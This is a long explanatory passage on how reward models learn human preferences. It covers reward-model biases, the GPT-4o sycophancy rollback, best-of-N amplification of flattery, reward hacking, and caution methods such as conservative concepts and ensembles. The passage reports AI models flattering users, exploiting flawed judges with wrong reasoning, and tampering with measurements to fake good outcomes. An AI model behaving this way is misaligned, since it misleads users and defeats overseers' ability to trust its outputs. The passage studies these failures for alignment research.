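The ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. To adapt one of their examples, suppose ten people want help with a tax form. A worked example is worth 10 to the six whose income resembles the one in the example, and nothing to the other four. A short summary is worth 1 to one of those four and 3 to everyone else. A link to the official guide is worth 2 to everybody. Each person always chooses the answer worth more to her.

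| Answer | Average value | Wins against the example | Wins against the summary | Wins against the link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6.0 | – | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Summary | 2.8 | 4 | – | 9 | 13 |
| Link | 2.0 | 4 | 1 | – | 5 |

The worked example is worth more than twice as much as the summary on average, and most people prefer it to each of the others. Yet the reward model ranks the summary first, scoring it about 1.17, against 1.03 for the worked example and 0 for the link. The summary leads because it beats the link so often. If the link had not been an option, the worked example would have come first.

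People can also exploit the rule. If two of the six who like the worked example claimed to prefer the link to the summary, the summary would drop to 11 wins and the worked example would lead.

Average utility isn't obviously the better standard. It requires a common scale for different people's values, and it gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. But ignoring strength of preference can also be harmful. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all users' pooled answers makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them.

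Comparisons can't show how much people gain or lose on average. If half of people gain 3 from an answer and the other half lose 1, the vote is tied and the average gain is 1. The vote is also tied if half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, but then the average loss is 1. The Borda ranking is guaranteed to match the ranking by average gain only under further conditions, for example if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option.

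### Length, style and flattery

Longer answers may get higher scores because they are better, so a correlation between length and score is weak evidence that a reward model rewards length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. They compared the scores of four reward models with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs of answers for each feature. The reward models disagreed with the people on 39.4 per cent of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

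Lists were different because people mostly preferred the version with a list, which the reward models scored higher 89.5 per cent of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the structured answer in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one answer was structured. Some of what researchers call format bias may therefore be a genuine preference for answers that are easy to scan. *BiasReducer* (2026) allows for this by testing style against quality and, separately, against what people chose.

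When only one of two answers contained jargon, people in the training data chose it only slightly more often than the other, 54.4 per cent of the time. The reward models favoured jargon much more often than the people in the experiment did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training can turn a small imbalance in the data into a strong bias in the model.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark, mostly on questions with known answers. The oldest favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that tendency, favoured short answers instead, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in ranking it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

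When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models' scores favoured it on 24 to 63 per cent of the questions that they otherwise got right. Scores also rose or fell with how closely the text resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, though some reached 0.4.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on 25 April, and by 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

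The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a thread on the company's forum).

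Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call". Measuring whether users like the answers is a poor test for sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to please them.

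The users who gave a thumbs-up may really have enjoyed the agreement. If so, it was part of what they preferred at that moment, though perhaps not part of what they would prefer on reflection. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that people might favour agreement over correction because they find it more supportive, or because they share the mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is right. The second effect should be stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

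### What optimisation adds

Suppose Mara tells a chatbot that smoking only at weekends is harmless. Of the answers the chatbot might write, 90 per cent correct her and 10 per cent agree with her. The reward model gives most of the agreeing answers its lowest scores, but one answer in a hundred agrees so warmly and fluently that it scores higher than any correction. The chatbot writes N answers and sends Mara the highest-scoring one.

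| Answers written (N) | Chance that Mara's answer agrees with her |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

A developer who tried this with two answers would conclude that the reward model discourages flattery. But with 256 answers, the chatbot nearly always finds one of the rare bad answers that score high.

Shapira and colleagues proved a general formula for this kind of selection. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of the chatbot's answers that score no higher than this one. Selecting the best of N changes the rate of agreement by

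N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of U^(N−1). With N = 64, this quantity is about 0.53 for an answer at the 99th percentile and practically zero for one at the median. Only the answers near the top matter, so a reward model can be right about flattery on average and still encourage it. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because stronger optimisation also gives more weight to the highest scores.

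Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Selecting from more answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward model already has.

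The harmful case is usually called over-optimisation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which the reward model's score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. They measured true performance with a second reward model that stood in for people, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human preferences.

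*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured accuracy directly while training a model on legal questions with an imperfect reward. Over the full run, 141 of 320 test answers went from right to wrong, and only 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also gained citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words.

Such a decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so selection does no harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on errors that vary between answers. Searching harder remains useful if extreme values are more common in the answers' true quality than in the errors. If extreme errors are more common, it eventually stops helping and may make the results worse.

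### Removing known features

One remedy is to train on counterfactual pairs, which differ mainly in the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers without a given feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep ranking the chosen answer higher. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery and from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. To use this method, developers must know which features the model should stop rewarding and be able to add each one to an answer without changing much else. They must also be right that people don't want those features, since training against lists can stop the model from learning a genuine preference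 for them.

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models after training. They compared a model's internal activity on, for example, hedged and direct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it. This reduced the effects of length and hedging and lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark by less than one percentage point. The method did not work for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right. It also requires labelled examples of every feature developers want to remove. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) likewise begins with a fixed list of style features to measure, such as length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

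Controlling one feature can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty neither raised confidence nor lowered accuracy. Penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models already favour confident answers.

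Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. The trained system will produce different answers from those in the test, and how they differ depends on the system the developers started with. Developers therefore have to optimise against the corrected reward model and examine the resulting answers. Even this test can only rule out a shift to features that the developers measure. Of 30 published studies of remedies, none reported enough evidence to show that the remedy had corrected the problem rather than shifting it.

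### When the confounder is a person's aim

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried causal regularisation, which penalises a reward model for relying on information that merely accompanies the cause of a choice. In their data, some judges had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, and the two groups had seen different kinds of prompts. Their reward model has a separate output for each aim. During training, a second network predicts the judge's aim from the reward model's internal features, and the reward model is penalised when the prediction is correct. The table shows accuracy when judges see the kind of prompt that usually goes with the other aim.

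| Training prompts that match the judge's aim | Ordinary model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The penalty helps as long as the training data contains some mismatched prompts. When it contains none, every version does only slightly better than guessing.

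The method also requires knowing each judge's aim, which real users rarely state. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their reasons, but people in the choice-blindness experiment gave reasons for choices they had never made. The two researchers also recommend collecting data with prompts assigned at random and answers that differ in one feature at a time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where people's choices conflict. Developers don't have to identify the hidden context to use it. The researchers trained such models on a mixture of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One version scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 32.1 per cent of the jailbreaks. This fell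 to 13.4 per cent when the researchers penalised answers with a wide range of scores, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

A wide range of scores doesn't show what people disagree about, so someone still has to find out. The method also depends on people disagreeing. If nearly everyone who chose a day-by-day plan also chose the longer answer, their choices would agree, and the reward model could give a narrow range of high scores to long answers with no plan.

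## Drawing the boundary of the concept narrowly

If every answer people liked was long and contained a day-by-day plan, a cautious system could approve only answers with both features. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a rule a conservative concept. It is simple, covers the known positive examples, and admits as little else as possible.

### Numbers and burritos

*Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety, introduces the idea with an example in which someone has a category of numbers in mind and answers questions about it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the category, and 4, 14 and 28 are not.

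The simplest rule that fits the four known members (3, 5, 13 and 19) is "odd", but it also admits infinitely many others, including −1. "Odd from 3 to 19" admits nine numbers, of which five are guesses (7, 9, 11, 15 and 17). "Prime from 3 to 19" admits seven, of which three are guesses (7, 11 and 17). A list of the four known members involves no guessing, but it isn't simple and excludes any new member.

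The same article asks how an AI that has seen five burritos and five other things could make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other things was a burrito with botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude one. If the designers added one to the negative examples, the AI might still accept a burrito with ricin, and if they added that too, it might accept one with radioactive iodine. Each negative example rules out only a danger that somebody has thought of. The five original burritos contained no poison, so a rule that accepts only burritos very similar to them could exclude poisons that nobody has listed.

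A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so a boundary around pictures of burritos would include both, however narrow it was. The boundary has to be drawn around the actual burritos that caused the pictures. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a system could tell some causes apart by what it expects to observe later. For example, moving the camera would show whether it was pointed at a real sandwich or a printed photograph of one. This test fails if the system can feed itself false images indefinitely, and the paper offers only a tentative remedy.

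### Clear cases of wanting something

For preferences, the idea is to count a state of the world as wanted only if it resembles states that somebody clearly wanted. Suppose an assistant has records of twenty days when Mara chose not to smoke, enjoyed herself, and was still glad a month later. The rule "no cigarettes" fits all twenty, but it also fits a day she spends locked in her flat. A conservative rule would also require other things the twenty days had in common, such as her going where she liked and seeing her friends. Arbital's article extends the idea to plans, so the assistant would also bring such days about in familiar ways; it might buy gum or invite a friend round, but it would not operate on her brain.

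The boundary has to go around whole days rather than individual preferences. A system that recorded only the preferences it was sure of would be less safe because it would leave out real ones, just as the cleaning robot's designers overlooked that the owner minds scratches. If the robot instead aimed for rooms like the ones its owner had clearly been happy with, it would avoid scratching the table, because those rooms had no scratched tables.

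A designer could also avoid choosing between the philosophers' accounts of genuine preference by counting a case as clear only when a person's choices, considered judgement and later feelings all agree. Most people's preference for gin over petrol would count as clear. But on the mornings when Mara buys cigarettes, her purchases and her words conflict, so this rule would leave open whether she genuinely wants them, which is the question that matters most for helping her.

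### Penalising everything the rule admits

A reader of Arbital's article asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. Another wrote this out as a formula, in which λ sets how much simplicity counts:

loss = 100(1 − λ) · (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) · (false negative rate) + λ · (complexity)

Minimising this loss would not produce a conservative concept in the example with numbers. "Odd" makes no mistakes on the seven known cases, so the weight of 100 multiplies zero, and the system would still learn "odd" because it is the simplest. A heavier penalty helps only if the training examples include the kind of case that the system would otherwise get wrong later. Yudkowsky replied to the reader that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about.

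Raising the threshold for acceptance doesn't work either. Suppose a classifier distinguishes screwdrivers from hammers by how narrow they are. It will assign its highest confidence to an object far narrower than any real screwdriver, so a higher threshold would exclude ordinary screwdrivers before it excluded that object.

*Open-Category Classification*, an essay on classifiers that recognise when an input is unlike their training data, proposes penalising a rule for how much it admits as well as for its complexity. Suppose, for example, that the only numbers are those from 1 to 100, the four rules have the complexities in the table, and each number a rule admits adds c to its penalty.

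| Rule | Numbers admitted | Complexity | Penalty at c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 50 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 51 | 101 |
| Odd from 3 to 19 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 12 | 21 |
| Prime from 3 to 19 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 11 | 18 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8.4 | 12 | 16 |

As c rises, the best rule changes from "odd" to "odd from 3 to 19", then to "prime from 3 to 19", and finally to the bare list. All four rules fit the data, so the designer sets how cautious the concept is by choosing c. The penalties also have to be added. A commenter on the essay first considered multiplying the region's size by the number of mistakes, then noticed that a rule admitting nothing would get a perfect score.

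A conservative concept differs from a classifier with a high threshold because it is penalized for every unfamiliar case it accepts, including unlabelled ones. But burritos are harder to count than numbers, because the system needs a measure of similarity that already reflects what matters to people. A lethal dose of botulinum toxin weighs far less than a grain of rice, so a system that compares burritos by the weight of their ingredients would treat a poisoned one as almost identical to a safe one. Taylor and colleagues are unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural category.

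### Learners that can answer "don't know"

Another way to be cautious is to let the system abstain. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a network that the US army trained to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise brightness.

A "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far and gives an answer only when they all agree. If it were shown an American tank in sunshine, the hypotheses "tank type" and "brightness" would disagree, so it would answer "don't know" and ask a person. If the person's answers are always right and one of the hypotheses is correct, each question eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis. A learner that starts with ten hypotheses therefore asks at most nine questions.

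A learner can ask about any case that fits some of its candidate concepts but not others. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of cases that such a learner would accept without asking. If the candidates are "odd", "odd from 3 to 19" and "prime from 3 to 19", the learner accepts 7, which fits all three, but asks about 9, which fits only the first two.

Efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee fails if the correct hypothesis is missing from the set. If the learner starts with every decomposition that fits Mara's behaviour, the set includes each reward function and its opposite, so the hypotheses never agree and the learner never stops asking. The designer has to exclude most of them first, with constraints of the kind that Armstrong proposes. The learner also treats each answer as correct, so if Mara answers a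 question without having a view, the learner may permanently discard the hypothesis that was right about her.

### Lowering scores where models disagree

Nobody can list all the hypotheses a large network might learn, so researchers train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and found that the models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely.

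There are several ways to combine such scores. Suppose eight of ten models score one answer 5 and the other two score it 0, while all ten score a rival answer 3. The first answer's scores have a variance of 4.

| Rule | Disputed answer | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 3 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 |

Only the plain average favours the disputed answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules come from one formula:

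cautious score = −τ · log(average of exp(−r/τ))

Here r is each model's score, and a smaller τ means more caution. The formula approaches the average score as τ grows, which doesn't reflect disagreement between the models, and approaches the lowest score as τ shrinks towards zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2τ. This simpler formula doesn't apply in this example because the scores form two groups, one of eight models and one of two. With τ = 0.25, the exact formula gives 0.4, but the simpler one gives −4, which is lower than any model's score.

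Banerjee and colleagues used a related penalty, which penalises a chatbot more for moving away from its starting behaviour where the reward is uncertain. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with the penalty and 80 times without it. The model ended up worse than it had started in 29 per cent of runs without the penalty and 5 per cent with it, while average performance was statistically unchanged. The risk also fell by 5 to 29 percentage points in six other pairings of a language model with a source of rewards. However, those six experiments drew each training reward at random from a range and treated the middle of the range as the true value, so the errors averaged zero by design. In the GPT-2 experiment, a larger reward model supplied the "true" values.

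*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounted rewards both when the models in an ensemble disagreed and when the people giving feedback did. In the best case, this reduced reward hacking by 93.6 per cent compared with nine other methods. The tests used decision-making tasks and simulated physical control, which are much simpler than conversation with people.

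### Errors that every model shares

These methods work when the models make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that if the models' errors are unbiased, the result of training on their average approaches the result of training on the true reward as the number of models grows. Reward hacking persists if the models share errors.

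Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part common to all the models, with variance s², and a part of its own, with variance u². The average score of J models then has an error variance of

s² + u²/J

If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 1, the error variance is 2 for a single model, 1.1 for the average of ten, and 1.01 for the average of a hundred. Averaging more models reduces only their individual errors. Disagreement between models also reflects only those errors, so if all ten models score flattery two points too high, their scores match and a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

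They also proved that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. If the true value of an answer were two points higher and every model's error were two points lower, the scores would be the same. A designer therefore needs outside evidence, such as questions with known answers. A single imperfect judge is not enough, because its mistakes look like errors that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two judges that work in different ways.

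*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an example of shared error, in which a language model was trained on mathematics problems and several models judged its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with more training the judges' scores kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most judges accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

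Reward models trained on the same people's choices are likely to share errors. For example, ten such models may all learn to reward length, in which case the designer can't detect the error by checking where the models disagree.

### Odd cases inside the boundary

Arbital's article acknowledges that a powerful search may find a harmful case within any boundary. If a conservative concept includes just one harmful burrito, and that burrito is the cheapest to make, a system that minimises cost will make it. Narrowing the boundary helps only if it happens to exclude that burrito.

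The article suggests treating an accepted case as suspect if it is the only one with the special property the system is looking for. But every plan is special in at least one way, because the system chose it. The article also suggests having the system mark the unusual steps in a plan for a person to check, which works only if the person can tell whether those steps are safe.

Another approach is to search less hard. Taylor and colleagues discuss quantilizers, systems that choose at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of their options. If one in a million of the burritos a system might ordinarily make is harmful, then at most one in ten thousand of the best 1 per cent is harmful. Quantilizing multiplies the risk by no more than a hundred, while a search for the very best burrito could make harm certain. But the designer has to find a range of options in which a random choice is nearly always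 safe and the best 1 per cent are good enough for the task.

### What a narrow boundary leaves out

A rule that stays close to familiar cases also rejects genuine preferences that are new. In the AXRP interview, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of the statement that all men are created equal. The people who wrote it did not have votes for women in mind, but he thinks votes for women follow fairly directly from it. A conservative concept of equality, fitted to the cases those writers accepted, would have excluded women.

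Such a rule would not have led a system to seek clean water for the women Nussbaum described in Andhra Pradesh. If Mara has smoked for thirty years, most of the days she has clearly enjoyed will have included cigarettes, and a life without them will be unfamiliar to her. When a system refuses to act on a doubtful preference, things usually stay as they are, which is good for people only if their present situation is good.

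This objection is much more serious for a system that has to decide what people want in general than for one with limited tasks. Arbital's article presents conservatism as one component of an AI that carries out specific requests, and someone who asks for a burrito loses little if they get an ordinary one.

### Listing the ways a concept could extend

Armstrong's alternative, concept extrapolation, is to work out the different ways a concept could extend to new cases and then choose between them. In his example, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Later, it meets pictures of smiling people with the word "sad". A conservative system would reject these pictures. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the expression and the word no longer match as they always had, and to form two candidate goals, one about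 faces and one about words.

The new images also limit the number of candidate features. An image of one zero above another has hundreds of features that could identify it, including every curve of each digit. If the AI then sees many images of a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit".

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate rewards, one for each goal. It could then show a person a picture for each candidate and ask which was correct.

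| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Asks one question, then pursues the chosen candidate | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did little better than one that always moved right, and it would jump against the right-hand wall while ignoring a coin behind it. The agent that asked a question went back for the coin, though it still missed it in more than a quarter of the levels. Some of its advantage may come from extra training, because unlike the ordinary agent, it had also trained on the new levels using its own estimate of the reward.

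Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, produce the algorithm's candidates by training several classifiers to fit the labelled examples but disagree confidently about some of the unlabelled ones, starting with those on which they already differ most. They train for disagreement because the classifiers in an ordinary ensemble may all make the same mistake. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures where the background usually matches the kind of bird, ordinary training classified 84.7 per cent of birds correctly, but only 51.1 per cent in the worst combination of bird and background. The new method raised these figures to 92.8 and 70.9 per cent. A similar method by Lee et al., in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, reached 91.0 and 67.7 per cent.

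These results depend on a guess about how often the candidate classifiers will disagree in the new data. With a lower guess, accuracy in the worst combination fell from 70.9 to 53.9 per cent, barely better than ordinary training. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, a study of such methods, found that the best learning algorithm depends on the unlabelled data, that using the second-best instead could reduce accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that producing more candidates did not solve these problems.

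Daniels and colleagues also tried their method on a problem closer to learning preferences about things people cannot observe. A classifier had to distinguish real good outcomes, such as a diamond still being in its vault, from ones an agent had faked by tampering with the measurements. A method that looked for signs of tampering did best on both tasks they tried, though theirs came within one percentage point of it on the diamond task.

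When nobody is available to answer a question, Armstrong suggests a compromise that does reasonably well under every candidate, as the agent that averaged its two rewards did. He thinks this often works because people's values tend to have diminishing returns, so most people would accept many different mixtures of liberty and freedom from pain. Compromise fails when the candidates are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined someone who wants a high bank balance until a certain date and a low one afterwards. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's words or behaviour pointed to it.

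In Mara's case, the evidence supports two opposing candidates, that she is a contented smoker and that she is a struggling quitter. Averaging the two gives an assistant little guidance, so it would have to ask her. In the game, one question was enough because the person answering already knew that the goal was the coin. Mara may not already know her answer, and her choice may depend on which pictures the assistant shows her.
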